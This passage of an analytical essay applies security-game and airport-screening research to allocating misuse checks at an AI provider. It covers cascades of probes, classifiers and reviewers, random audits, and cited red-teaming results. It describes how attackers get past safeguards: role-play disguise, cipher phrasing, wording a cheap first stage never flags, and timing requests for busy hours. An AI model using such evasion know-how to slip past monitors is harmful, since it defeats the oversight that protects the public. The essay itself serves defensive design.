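Press and Meng both take the probabilities $p_i$ as given, whatever the defender does with them. An attacker who adapts violates this assumption. Suppose the six people in the example are six accounts and the wrongdoer can choose which one to use. If he knows the sampling probabilities, he picks the account with the lowest one. The defender then needs 10 checks on average under the proportional rule, 7.24 under the square-root rule and 6 under uniform sampling. Of these three rules, those that give more weight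 to the old probabilities do worse.

Updating the probabilities doesn't help. If the defender notices that the misuse now comes from the five accounts it had thought less risky, and checks only those, the wrongdoer moves to the sixth, which it no longer checks. Only uniform sampling gives him no reason to move. In this example it is also the equalising rule, since the six accounts are worth the same to him. Press also recognises this advantage, and calls uniform sampling robust against false assumptions. *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (Harcourt, 2006) reports a blunter case against profiling from Raymond Kelly, then New York City's police commissioner. Kelly said that the 9/11 hijackers had shaved and gone to topless bars to blend in, and that profiling is ineffective because it assumes that terrorists won't adapt.

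When the options differ in harm, an attacker can exploit both uniform sampling and the square-root rule. In the running example, the attacker's calculated strategy was to choose H 13% of the time and M 87% of the time. Suppose the defender treats these figures as fixed probabilities, multiplies each by the harm value, and divides by the number of requests in the class to get a risk per request. The risk is the same in H and M, because M's larger share of attempts is offset by its larger number of requests and lower harm per attempt. Both the proportional rule and the square-root rule would therefore check 20% of each class. An attacker who sees this chooses H and expects a payoff of 8.00, compared with 5.22 under the equalising rule.

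As the budget grows, the square-root rule keeps the ratio between the coverage of two classes the same until one of them reaches 100%, and every class with any misuse gets some checks. Under the equalising rule, coverage of H is 3.7 times that of M with 20,000 checks and 1.75 times with 40,000, and L gets none in either case.

### Better targeting and total misuse

Attackers can also react by giving up. Persico and Todd (2005), in *Passenger Profiling, Imperfect Screening, and Airport Security*, model this when each screener goes where he expects to find the most attackers. They wrote when the US government was considering CAPPS II, a computer system that would rate the threat each passenger posed based on identity checks, credit records and travel patterns.

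The model has two equally large groups of passengers. Each passenger privately knows what he would gain from a crime, and commits it if this gain exceeds his expected loss, which is the search rate in his group times the chance that a search detects him times what he loses if detected. Searching a group more therefore reduces crime in it. Unbiased screeners search the group where they are more likely to catch someone, so if they search both groups, the hit rate (the share of searches that succeed) must be the same in both.

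Suppose the screeners cannot tell the groups apart and search both equally until a system like CAPPS lets them distinguish the groups. They then shift searches to the group with more crime. Crime falls in that group but rises in the other, so total crime may rise or fall.

An invented example shows how total crime can rise. Without searches, 10% of each group would commit a crime. Searching everyone would lower that rate by two percentage points in group 1 and by six in group 2. The screeners can search half of all passengers, and every search of a criminal succeeds.

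| Searches | Crime in group 1 | Crime in group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each group | 9% | 7% | 8% |
| 75% of group 1, 25% of group 2 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| All of group 2 | 10% | 4% | 7% |

The second row shows the outcome when the screeners can distinguish the groups. Their hit rate rises from 8% to 8.5%, but crime also rises. To minimize crime, they would have to search only group 2, where people are easier to deter. A screener trying to maximize successful searches would not do that, because he could catch 10% of the people he searched in group 1 but only 4% in group 2.

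Persico and Todd doubt that airports are like this. They point out that directed US customs searches were about six times as likely to find contraband as random ones, and conjecture that dropping CAPPS would raise crime. The figure shows how much offending differs between kinds of travellers but not how strongly each kind responds to searching, so it supports their conjecture only indirectly.

Improving the searches themselves is a surer way to reduce crime, because in the model a higher chance of detection always lowers the crime rate. If nearly everyone in a group is honest, better detection in that group also leads to fewer searches of it, because offending falls by more than the chance of detection rises.

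Manski reaches a similar conclusion for a planner who sets the search rates himself and counts the cost of searches. Suppose a completed crime does harm of 100, a search costs 8, and searching an offender always stops the crime. In one group, 7% offend whatever the search rate. A search there prevents harm of 7 on average, less than it costs, so the planner should search nobody. In another group, 5% offend without searches, and the rate falls steadily to zero as the search rate rises to 100%. The first searches there prevent harm of 10 each, half by stopping crimes and half by deterring them, and the best search rate is 20%. The planner should therefore search only the group with less crime.

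### The dispute over fixed threat probabilities

Government agencies have met the same problem when they divide money for protection among possible targets. After the attacks of September 2001, several methods for setting priorities in the United States relied on the formula

$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{consequence},$$

in which threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that it succeeds, and consequence the resulting damage. It comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed to estimate how complex systems fail. For request screening, the factors would be the share of misuse attempts in a class, the chance that no deep check stops an attempt, and the harm value.

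Cox (2008), *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that scores from this formula can't guide the allocation of defences. One objection is that the formula ignores correlations between its factors. For example, suppose that on half of all days attackers are certain to strike a class of requests and do harm of 10, and on the other half they don't strike and could do no harm. The average threat is 0.5 and the average consequence is 5, so the formula gives 2.5, but the true average harm is 5. A second class with a constant threat of 0.6 and a constant consequence of 6 has a risk of 3.6, so the formula wrongly ranks it above the first, even though every average is correct. Cox's more basic objection is that intelligent opponents adapt, so estimating the probabilities of their actions directly can be misleading. He recommends models in which the defender predicts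 the attacker's best response to each defence and then chooses, as in a Stackelberg game.

The formula's defenders, Barry Ezell and colleagues, replied in 2010 that expected loss is a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. In their view, probabilities of attack depend on current knowledge in the same way as probabilities of natural hazards or equipment failures. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answer with small examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking always picks the middle one. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The two attacks ranked most likely therefore have a probability of zero.

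Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may know things that the defender doesn't. In another example, attack A succeeds with probability 30% and attack B with probability 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. In a standard analysis, the attacker chooses B, so the defender protects only against B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. With probability 40% he learns that it wouldn't, and tries A instead. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both saves 576,000.

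Ezell objected that analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that the alternatives would work for real terrorism risks. In their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox say that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have, and that a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also cite an evaluation of a US military system for predicting international crises. Simple models that mostly repeated the previous period's events came close to the target of 80% accuracy, but failed to predict the start or end of any conflict. A provider that predicted each month's misuse from the month before could seem accurate until attackers changed their behavior.

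Brown and Cox's logic is right, but their examples don't show how much worse the formula performs in practice. In their example with two attacks, the difference is about 6% of the lives saved, and they acknowledge that the standard plan would be correct if the attacker's research could change the odds only slightly. The National Research Council, an advisory body to the US government, agreed with their main point in a 2008 review of a government tool that rated the risk from 28 biological agents. It concluded that the probability of an adversary's choice should be an output of the analysis rather than an input, and recommended against using the tool in its existing form. But the US Federal Emergency Management Agency still ranked urban areas by risk in 2018 to help divide security grants, according to the congressional auditor GAO.

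### When ranking by risk is right

If most of the traffic that matters comes from misusers who never think about the checks, past frequencies are a good guide, and the provider should check requests in order of the expected harm that a check prevents. Suppose 100 such misusers a day send 10 requests in H, 10 in M and 80 in L, which would do harm of 240 if unchecked. A deep check prevents harm of 0.005 on average in H, 0.00075 in M and 0.00009 in L, so the best plan is to check all of H, which prevents harm of 100. The equalising rule prevents only about 56.

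If there are also attackers who adapt, checking all of H lets each of them do harm of 6.00 in M instead of 5.22. With these figures, checking all of H is still the best plan when there are fewer than 57 adaptive attackers a day, and the equalising rule is best above that number. The provider may find it hard to tell which case it is in, because checking all of H catches ten careless misusers a day and no one else, whether there are five adaptive attackers or five hundred.

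Ranking requests by estimated risk is also right when attackers cannot change class and will attack however heavily their class is screened. For example, someone who wants to know how to culture a particular virus may be unable to disguise the question. Manski's model meets the first condition by letting search rates depend only on characteristics that people can't alter. His two groups show why the second condition is needed, since a planner who ignored deterrence would have searched neither.

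Accidental harm meets both conditions. Brown and Cox accept probabilistic risk assessment for earthquakes and tornadoes, which occur regardless of the defences. The closest equivalent for an AI provider is a user who asks in good faith which cleaning products to combine and gets an answer that would produce a toxic gas. Such users don't choose their requests to avoid a check, so last month's accidents are a reasonable forecast of next month's, at least until the model or its users change.

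## Several kinds of check and many classes

So far the defender has had one kind of deep check, which never misses. A real provider has several kinds, each of which has its own capacity and misses different attacks. Airports face the same problem. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens about 800 million air passengers a year in the United States, used to screen everyone equally and then began to offer lighter screening to people who accept a background check. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) worked with the TSA on a further step, making a passenger's screening depend on both risk level and flight. They call their model a threat screening game.

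The game resembles request screening because harmless people and attackers use up the same screening capacity. An X-ray machine spends nearly all its time on ordinary travellers, whereas a guard on patrol protects a fixed list of targets.

### The parts of the game

| Part | At an airport | At an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Passengers with one risk level on one flight | Requests on one subject from one account tier |
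| Kind of check | X-ray machine, metal detector | Activation probe, large classifier, human reviewer |
| Combination of checks | X-ray and metal detector | Probe and human reviewer |
| Attack method | Non-metallic explosive worn on the body | Harmful question inside a role-play |
| Attacker type | The risk level the TSA has given him | The account tier he has access to |

Account tiers group accounts by level of trust, such as new accounts, long-standing accounts and accounts belonging to a verified organisation. An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the AI model's internal state while the model processes a request. This takes much less computation than having a second large model read the text.

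Each kind of check has a capacity, the number of entrants it can handle in a given period. The defender sends every entrant through exactly one of the permitted combinations of checks, the lightest of which may be a single check that uses few resources. Each combination has a detection probability for each attack method. If the checks miss attempts independently, the defender can calculate this probability from their individual detection rates. For example, a check that catches 50% of attempts and another that catches 60% would together catch 80%. But a probe and a classifier trained on the same examples will tend to miss the same attempts, so it is safer to measure each combination directly.

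The attacker picks a class to pose as and a method of attack. His type limits which classes he can pick. He knows his type, but the defender knows only how common each type is. The full model also divides the day into time windows. The defender can solve each window separately when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) covers attackers who time their arrival for a gap in screening.

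### Why the attacker uses the worst-detected method

Suppose a misuser can ask a question from class H, the pathogen questions with harm value 10, either in neutral technical language or as part of a role-play. The large classifier detects dangerous technical content but often misses it in a role-play. The human reviewers recognise the role-play as a disguise, but they are not biologists and can miss the danger in a technical question. The detection rates in this example are invented.

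| Screening of H | Technical question | Role-play | Attacker's choice | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe only | 40% | 10% | Role-play | 9.00 |
| Probe and classifier | 90% | 30% | Role-play | 7.00 |
| Probe and reviewer | 60% | 80% | Technical question | 4.00 |
| Classifier for 25%, reviewer for 75% | 67.5% | 67.5% | Either | 3.25 |

If 90% of past attempts were technical questions, the classifier would look better in the provider's records, since it would have caught 84% of all past attempts and the reviewers 62%. Once attackers know that the classifier screens H, they all switch to role-play, and the classifier catches 30% of their attempts.

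Mixing the two combinations at random does better than using either alone, for the same reason that random coverage of two classes does. The mixture in the last row makes both methods equally likely to fail. But it would take 15,000 human reviews a day for H alone, so the provider also has to consider capacity.

### The linear program

Let $x_{i,t}$ be the average number of requests in class $i$ that the defender sends through combination $t$. As before, $N_i$ is the number of requests in the class and $v_i$ its harm value, and an attempt that the defender detects does no harm. $E_{t,m}$ is the probability that combination $t$ detects method $m$, and $L_r$ is the capacity of check $r$. Attackers of type $\theta$ make up a share $p_\theta$ of all attackers and can pose only as the classes in the set $C_\theta$. The defender solves

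$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_\theta p_\theta z_\theta\\ \text{subject to}\quad & v_i\,(1 - d_{i,m}) \le z_\theta &&\text{for every type } \theta,\ \text{class } i \in C_\theta,\ \text{method } m,\\ & d_{i,m} = \sum_t E_{t,m}\,\frac{x_{i,t}}{N_i} &&\text{for every class } i,\ \text{method } m,\\ & \sum_{t \ni r}\sum_i x_{i,t} \le L_r &&\text{for every check } r,\\ & \sum_t x_{i,t} = N_i,\quad x_{i,t} \ge 0 &&\text{for every class } i,\ \text{combination } t,\\ & x_{i,t} = \sum_P q_P\,P_{i,t},\quad \sum_P q_P = 1,\quad q_P \ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

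The objective sums the worst-case harm from each type, weighted by how common the type is. The first constraint makes $z_\theta$ at least as large as the expected harm from any class and method open to that type. The next line computes the chance of detection by multiplying the share of the class that goes through each combination by how well that combination detects the method, then summing over combinations. The capacity constraint limits the total number of requests whose combination includes check $r$, written $t \ni r$. The line after it sends every request through some combination.

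The last line requires the averages to be achievable with real assignments. Each $P$ is a complete assignment of whole requests to combinations that respects every capacity, and $q_P$ is the probability that the defender uses it. This line makes the program hard to solve because the number of possible assignments is enormous. Without it, the program is small and easy to solve.

In the running example, suppose the probe runs on every request and the provider can make 20,000 classifier checks and 10,000 human reviews a day. The provider uses the three combinations in the table above, detection rates are the same in every class, and the attacker can pose as any class. The lowest possible worst-case harm is then 5.15. One way to achieve it is to give all 10,000 reviews and about 3,478 classifier checks to H, and the other 16,522 classifier checks to M, the questions about breaking into networks.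 L again gets only the probe.

Under this allocation, the attacker always prefers role-play, since a technical question would bring him at most 4.13. Improving the classifier's detection of technical questions from 90% to 100% would therefore change nothing, but improving its detection of role-play from 30% to 50% would lower worst-case harm to 4.89. In this example, a human review is worth 3.5 classifier checks because it raises role-play detection by 70 percentage points and a classifier check raises it by 20.

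### Attackers who can pose only as some classes

Attacker types can completely change the best allocation. Suppose 5,000 of the day's 20,000 requests in H come from new accounts and 15,000 from established ones, and the provider has 5,000 perfect deep checks to use on H. If every attacker can use either kind of account, the best policy checks 25% of each group, and worst-case harm is 7.5.

Now suppose that 80% of attackers have only a new account and 20% have only an established one. The best policy is to check every request from a new account and none from an established one, which lowers expected harm to 2.0. The equalising rule still applies among the classes open to one type of attacker. It doesn't apply between new and established accounts, because no attacker can move between them, so the provider should rank those two groups by risk.

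The improvement from 7.5 to 2.0 depends entirely on that restriction. If attackers can buy or steal established accounts, they will all use them, and the same policy leaves a harm of 10.

### When averages match no real assignment

Suppose a provider has three kinds of expensive check, A, B and C, and each can handle one request an hour. A thorough examination uses two of them (AB, BC or AC), and all other requests get only a basic filter. If the provider sent an average of half a request an hour through each pair, every check would handle exactly one request an hour. This satisfies the capacity constraints, so the program would allow 1.5 thorough examinations an hour. But any two pairs share a check, so only one pair can run in any real hour, and the true maximum is 1.

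*Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2013) identifies which constraints avoid this problem. The averages form a table with a row for each class and a column for each combination, and each constraint limits the sum of some group of cells. A set of constraints is a hierarchy if, for any two of its groups, one contains the other or they share no cells. Constraints that can be divided into two hierarchies form a bihierarchy. If the constraints form a bihierarchy and all the limits are whole numbers, real assignments can produce any averages that satisfy the constraints. When every row and every column has a limit, a bihierarchy is also necessary, because without one, some choice of limits allows averages that real assignments cannot produce.

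In a threat screening game, the rows form one hierarchy because no two classes share a cell. Each check's capacity constraint covers the columns of all the combinations that include that check. These constraints usually overlap without being nested, as they do for A, B and C.

An example from Brown and colleagues has three classes of three people each and two kinds of check, each with a capacity of six. The permitted combinations are check 1 alone, both checks, and check 2 alone. The program's averages, summed over the three classes, are as follows.

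| | Check 1 alone | Both checks | Check 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of people | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Check 1 handles 5.8 people on average and check 2 handles 6.0. The two capacity constraints overlap in the middle column, which covers people who get both checks. The defender can remove the overlap by splitting one check's capacity into two whole-number quotas, one for people who get both checks and one for people who get only that check. Splitting check 2 fails because an average of 2.8 people get both checks and 3.2 get check 2 alone. Those groups need quotas of at least 3 and 4, which exceed the capacity of six. Splitting check 1 into quotas of 3 and 3 works because 2.8 people get both checks and 3.0 get check 1 alone.

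The Marginal Guided Algorithm, which Brown's group developed, automates this choice. It first solves the linear program without the last line, then handles the overlaps one at a time.

- If the averages send a whole number of people through the shared combinations, the algorithm sets the quota at that number.
- If the check has at least one unit of spare capacity, the algorithm rounds both quotas up.
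- Otherwise, it creates two branches, one with the shared quota rounded down and one with it rounded up. Either branch may rule out the original averages.

The algorithm leaves the cases that require branching until last. When it finishes, the constraints in every branch form a bihierarchy, and the defender solves the linear program again over all mixtures of the branches. Real assignments can always produce the resulting solution, which is optimal if the algorithm never had to branch.

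To use the solution, the defender picks a branch at random with the computed weights and draws an actual assignment by a method from Budish and colleagues. The method splits the table of averages into two tables that are each closer to whole numbers, picks one with a weighted coin toss, and repeats until every number is whole.

The example with nine people shows how splitting works, but splitting isn't necessary there. Since everyone has to go through some combination, letting at most six people use check 1 is the same as sending at least three through check 2 alone. With the limit rewritten this way, the two capacity limits apply to separate columns, so real assignments can produce any averages that satisfy them. No similar rewriting works for the example with A, B and C.

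### Why the exact problem is hard

Brown and colleagues prove that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard. Xu explains why using the independent set problem, which is to find the largest group of points in a network with no line between any two of them. In the screening version, each point becomes a combination of checks, and each line becomes a kind of check that can handle one person. Two combinations that share a check cannot both run, just as two joined points cannot both be in the group. A method that finds the assignment screening the most people would therefore also find the largest independent set, and no fast general method for that is known.

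Sinha and colleagues, in their work on scaling up security games, show that the difficulty arises even with a single class of passengers. They prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a result within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. They put the number of possible assignments in their airport problem at about 10³³.

These are worst cases, built from many checks that can each handle one person. The problem is much easier for a provider with three kinds of check and capacities in the thousands. In the running example, the provider can round the classifier checks down to whole numbers and send the leftover requests through the probe alone, which raises worst-case harm by less than 0.0001. The difficulty could return with scarce specialists, such as a virologist who can review only a few requests an hour.

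Capacities that can be exceeded slightly also help. Budish and colleagues give the example of a school with overlapping quotas for white students and for boys. If the school ignores one quota when drawing the assignment, it will exceed that quota by at most one student, so it can set the quota one lower if the quota is strict. A provider could treat a limit on classifier checks the same way.

The problem becomes harder when the attacker's gain differs from the harm he does. Schlenker, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Get Me to My GATE On Time*, prove that the game with several attacker types is then NP-hard even if the defender needs only averages. In their proof, each type chooses between two flights, and to steer him to the one it prefers, the defender has to check every passenger in his class on the other. Steering each type therefore uses some number of checks and brings some benefit,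 and the defender has to decide which types to steer with the checks it has. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable selection of items into a bag of limited size. The earlier method solves one program for each choice the attacker could make. With several types, it would need one for each combination of their choices, which is about 10¹³ programs for 10 types with 20 options each.

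### Run time and quality in random games

Brown and colleagues tested their algorithm on randomly generated games modelled on the airport, with 5 risk levels, 5 kinds of check, 10 combinations of checks, 3 attack methods and one time window. The harm from an undetected attack was a random number between 1 and 10, and a detected attack did no harm. They varied the number of flights and averaged the results over 30 games for each setting.

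The researchers compared the Marginal Guided Algorithm with column generation, until then the leading exact method for large security games. Column generation starts with a few assignments and repeatedly adds the one that would help the defender most. It would reach the optimum if it ran for long enough, but the researchers stopped it after 1,000 rounds, a limit it often reached. It was several orders of magnitude slower than the Marginal Guided Algorithm, and its solutions were worse. The Marginal Guided Algorithm took little longer than the program for averages, and its solutions were as good in these games, even in the larger ones where it often had to branch. No real policy can do better than that program's solution, so the algorithm had no measurable loss.

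The Marginal Guided Algorithm was too slow at full airport scale. In tests by Sinha's group with 6 risk levels, 8 kinds of check and 20 combinations, it reached a 60-minute limit at 110 flights, or 660 classes. Atlanta's airport can have 220 departures in an hour, and the TSA would need a new solution for every hour. The group's own method rounds the averages at random, then moves people from overloaded checks to checks with room. Where possible, it moves people in the largest classes, since moving one person there affects coverage least. The method took about 10 seconds for 110 flights and under 25 seconds for 280, and its average loss of quality never exceeded 1.49%.

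Brown's group also compared putting all passengers in one class, dividing them by risk level, and dividing them by both risk level and flight. The finest division gave the best protection at every number of flights. It could not have done worse than the others, because the defender can always treat two classes alike. It did better because it let the defender move checks from one flight to another. In one game with five flights, the two coarser divisions didn't allow this, and they protected flight 5 adequately but left flight 3 vulnerable. Uniform checking does badly in the running example for the same reason.

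### The game at an AI provider

Brown and colleagues also meant their model for non-physical threats, and Kim and colleagues list cybersecurity and auditing among the existing applications of security games. An AI provider's version would be small compared with an airport's. With 4 account tiers and 50 subjects, it would have 200 classes. If the probe runs on every request, there are at most four combinations of checks: the probe alone, or the probe followed by the classifier, a reviewer or both. With 10 attack methods, the program for averages has 800 unknown allocations and about 2,000 constraints on harm, and standard software solves it in seconds.

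The provider can also arrange its checks so that real assignments can produce any averages the program returns. One way is to send reviewers only requests that the classifier also examines. Every combination that includes a reviewer then includes the classifier, and every combination that includes the classifier includes the probe, so the capacity constraints are nested and the whole set forms a bihierarchy. Another way is never to send a request to both the classifier and a reviewer, as in the running example. The overlap that the Marginal Guided Algorithm has to repair arises only when some requests get the classifier but not a reviewer, some get a reviewer but not the classifier, and some get both.

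Other parts of the translation are weaker. A boarding pass fixes a passenger's flight, but the provider has to infer the subject of a request from its text, which the attacker writes. The game also assigns checks by class alone, regardless of what an earlier check found, so it cannot represent a cascade. And it has no penalty for flagging a harmless request.

The list of attack methods may be the biggest problem. The program accounts only for methods the defender has listed, using the detection rates the defender has measured. An airport can test its machines against known explosives, but people keep finding new ways to phrase a request. Suppose attackers in the running example find a third method, such as writing the question in an obscure cipher, that every combination of checks detects only 5% of the time. The provider's program still gives a worst-case harm of 5.15, but an attacker who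 uses the cipher in H can expect 9.5. Adding the new method to the program would correct the estimate but not reduce the harm, which is 9.5 under every allocation of the existing checks.

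## Cheap checks, expensive checks and human reviewers

AI companies use cascades, in which requests first go through a check that takes little compute, and only those that look suspicious go on to a deeper one. This lets a limited number of deep checks cover much more traffic. But the provider never looks again at requests that pass the first check, so an attacker only has to get past that one.

### What a cascade costs and catches

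Suppose the first stage costs $c_1$ per request and escalates a share $e$ of all requests to a second stage, which costs $c_2$. The first stage escalates a share $s_1$ of misuse attempts, and the second stage catches a share $s_2$ of the attempts that reach it. Then

$$\text{average cost} = c_1 + e\,c_2,\qquad \text{total sensitivity} = s_1 s_2.$$

If a first-stage check costs 1% as much as a deep check and escalates 2% of requests to one, screening all traffic costs 3% as much as running a deep check on every request. If the first stage escalates 95% of misuse attempts and the deep check catches 90% of those, the two stages together catch 85.5% of attempts.

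The product is exact only if $s_2$ is measured on attempts that the first stage escalated. A developer who tests each stage separately on all attempts and finds catch rates of 95% and 90% can conclude only that the cascade catches between 85% and 90%. It catches 85% if the stages never miss the same attempt, and 90% if the deep check also misses everything the first stage misses. Overlap in what the stages miss therefore helps a cascade, but it hurts combinations of checks in the threat screening game, where an alarm from any one check stops the attacker.

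A cascade refuses a harmless request only if both stages flag it. The provider can therefore let the first stage flag more requests, because a false alarm there only leads to one more check. But the cascade's total sensitivity cannot exceed the first stage's sensitivity, $s_1$, however good the second stage is.

### Four systems measured at Anthropic

The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compares four systems that stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first, the last-generation system, uses one classifier for requests and another for answers. The second replaces both with a single exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. The third is a cascade whose first-stage model is about a third the size of its second-stage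 model. The fourth, the production system, uses an activation probe as the first stage and scores each escalated request with a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
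| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The last column comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system before real attackers do. The testers looked for a single method for getting answers to eight forbidden questions. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that works on more than five of them, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model would give. Against the production system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, and no method worked on all eight questions.

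The cost formula explains most of the savings. Moving to a newer second-stage model alone cut the cost from 150 to about 50. The two-stage cascade escalates about 10% of traffic, for a predicted cost of 50 × (1/3 + 0.10), or about 22. The probe costs almost nothing and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, for a predicted cost of 50 × 0.055, or about 2.8. Both predictions are about a fifth below the measured cost, but they reproduce the eightfold difference between the cascades. The cheap stage accounted for about 77% of the first cascade's cost, so making that stage nearly free saved more than reducing escalation could have.

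The evidence on robustness is weaker than the decimal places in the four rates imply, because those rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities. If the production system had been as easy to break as the previous generation, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and the bounty terms also changed between the second and third systems. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found methods that worked on every question against the two-stage cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

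The comparison does support the more modest claim that the fortyfold reduction in compute from the exchange classifier caused no visible loss of robustness. It is also a better test than a fixed set of old attacks, because the testers could adapt to the system. But the rate of 0.005 per thousand measures how hard it is to find a method that works. Once an attacker has one, it works on most questions until the provider changes the classifiers, so the rate is not the chance that his next attempt will succeed.

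### Cascades at Google and OpenAI

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe trained on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each request. The cascade passes requests with very low scores, treats those with very high scores as attacks, and sends the rest to a language model to classify. When it sent 8% of requests to Flash, it made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone. Another setting made fewer errors than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, which by the cost formula means sending Flash about 2% of requests. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the error rankings are less certain than the cost savings.

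"Errors" here means a weighted score. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. The best system under these weights may not be the best against an attacker who adapts. When another model had rewritten attack prompts to disguise them, the team's chosen probe missed 42% and Flash alone missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their findings nevertheless informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

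The first stage can also have an easier task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cascade whose fast first tier checks only whether a conversation concerns either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Content flagged by any of its classifiers goes to a second tier, a reasoning model that places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In some higher-risk uses, classifiers also monitor the model's activations while it writes. If they detect a warning pattern, the system pauses the answer until a separate check confirms or dismisses the warning.

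A topic filter has to escalate a lot of harmless traffic. In the running example, it would send all pathogen questions (H) and all questions about breaking into networks (M) to the second tier. That takes 100,000 deep checks a day instead of 20,000, but reduces worst-case harm to 1, the value of the unchecked class L. To get past such a filter, an attacker has to hide the topic of his question, which is probably harder than making a biology question look innocent.

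### What the first stage passes

A cheap check can confidently pass a new kind of attack instead of escalating it. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a cascade of a text-pattern filter, a simple word-frequency classifier and a small neural network. They trained the word-frequency classifiers on four collections of attack prompts and tested them on five others. The classifier in the cascade gave 72% of the unfamiliar attacks a confident score of harmless, so these never reached the neural network. It missed them because their wording differed from its training data, although the attackers had not tried to fool it.

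The remedy is a random audit, in which the provider sends a share $a$ of the passed requests to the second stage anyway. Total sensitivity becomes

$$s_2\,\bigl(s_1 + a(1 - s_1)\bigr),$$

and the average cost rises to $c_1 + \bigl(e + a(1-e)\bigr)c_2$. For a phrasing that the first stage always misses, $s_1$ is zero and the audit is the only protection left.

In the running example, suppose the provider runs a probe on H and M that flags 5% of the harmless requests in each, or 5,000 a day. The probe also flags every ordinary misuse attempt, but an adaptive attacker has found a phrasing that it never flags. The provider has 20,000 perfect deep checks, so it can use up to 15,000 for audits.

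| Use of the deep checks | Ordinary attempts caught in H | Worst-case harm from the adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No probe, equalising rule | 47.8% | 5.22 |
| Flagged requests only | 100% | 10.00 |
| Flagged requests and 1,000 audits in H | 100% | 9.47 |
| Flagged requests and 15,000 audits in H and M | 100% | 5.49 |

The last row applies the equalising rule to the passed traffic, auditing 45.1% of it in H and 8.5% in M. Compared with having no probe, this gives slightly less protection against the adaptive attacker but catches every ordinary one. The provider can therefore use both the cascade and the game, as long as it uses the checks saved by the cascade to audit passed traffic.

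A small audit of 1,000 checks lowers worst-case harm by only 5%. Its main benefit is that it finds misuse the probe missed, which the provider's records would not otherwise show. If attackers send 20 requests a day in H with the new phrasing, the audit finds about one a day, and the provider can retrain the probe on it. The provider can also estimate the total by dividing the number of cases found by the audit rate. One case at an audit rate of 5.3% suggests about 19, although with so few cases the true number could easily be three times as high.

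### Human reviewers and queues

People usually come last in the sequence because they are slow. At the production system's rates, a service with a million requests a day would escalate 55,000 and refuse 500. At five minutes each, reviewers would need about 4,600 hours a day for the escalated requests and 42 hours for the refused ones, most of which would be false alarms, as in the calculation at the beginning.

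OpenAI applies human review to accounts. An account that reaches a set level of risk may get a deeper automated review and in some cases a manual one. The company can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access or ban it. Such a review can only prevent later answers, since the user already has the earlier ones.

Cases can also queue when there are enough reviewers on average. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 cases a day at a constant rate, about 417 an hour, and exactly 10,000 arrive. If 600 arrive each hour for the first twelve hours and 233 each hour for the next twelve, 2,200 cases are waiting at the end of the busy period. The last of them waits over five hours, and the average wait for all cases that day is 2.6 hours.

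If the provider avoids the queue by checking a smaller share of requests at busy times, attackers can wait for those times. In the running example, suppose traffic is 50% above average for half the day and 50% below for the other half, while the 20,000 deep checks are spread evenly over the hours. Even if the provider recomputes coverage every hour, worst-case harm is 5.65 in busy hours and 3.91 in quiet ones. An attacker who can choose the hour can cause harm of 5.65, compared with 5.22 if checks were proportional to traffic. Such an attacker chooses among hours as among classes, so the extra checks in quiet hours don't reduce the harm.

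*Staying Ahead of the Game* (McCarthy, Vayanos and Tambe, 2017) presents a method for planning airport screening when the screeners know how many passengers will fly but not when they will arrive. The method sets the share of each passenger class that goes to each screening team as a linear function of the arrivals so far. Passengers can spill over into the next hour's queue, with a penalty. The plan guards against the worst pattern of arrivals, as if the attacker always happened to strike at the worst moment.

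In tests on 30 random games, each with 10,000 simulated arrival patterns, a plan based on average arrivals broke its own constraints in about 98% of the patterns, and the robust plan did so in 0.5%. Even after simple repairs to the average-based plan, the robust plan did more than 50% better on average and more than 100% better in the worst case. An AI provider has no flight manifest and so knows less than airport screeners, but it can add computing capacity at short notice, which an airport cannot do with X-ray machines.

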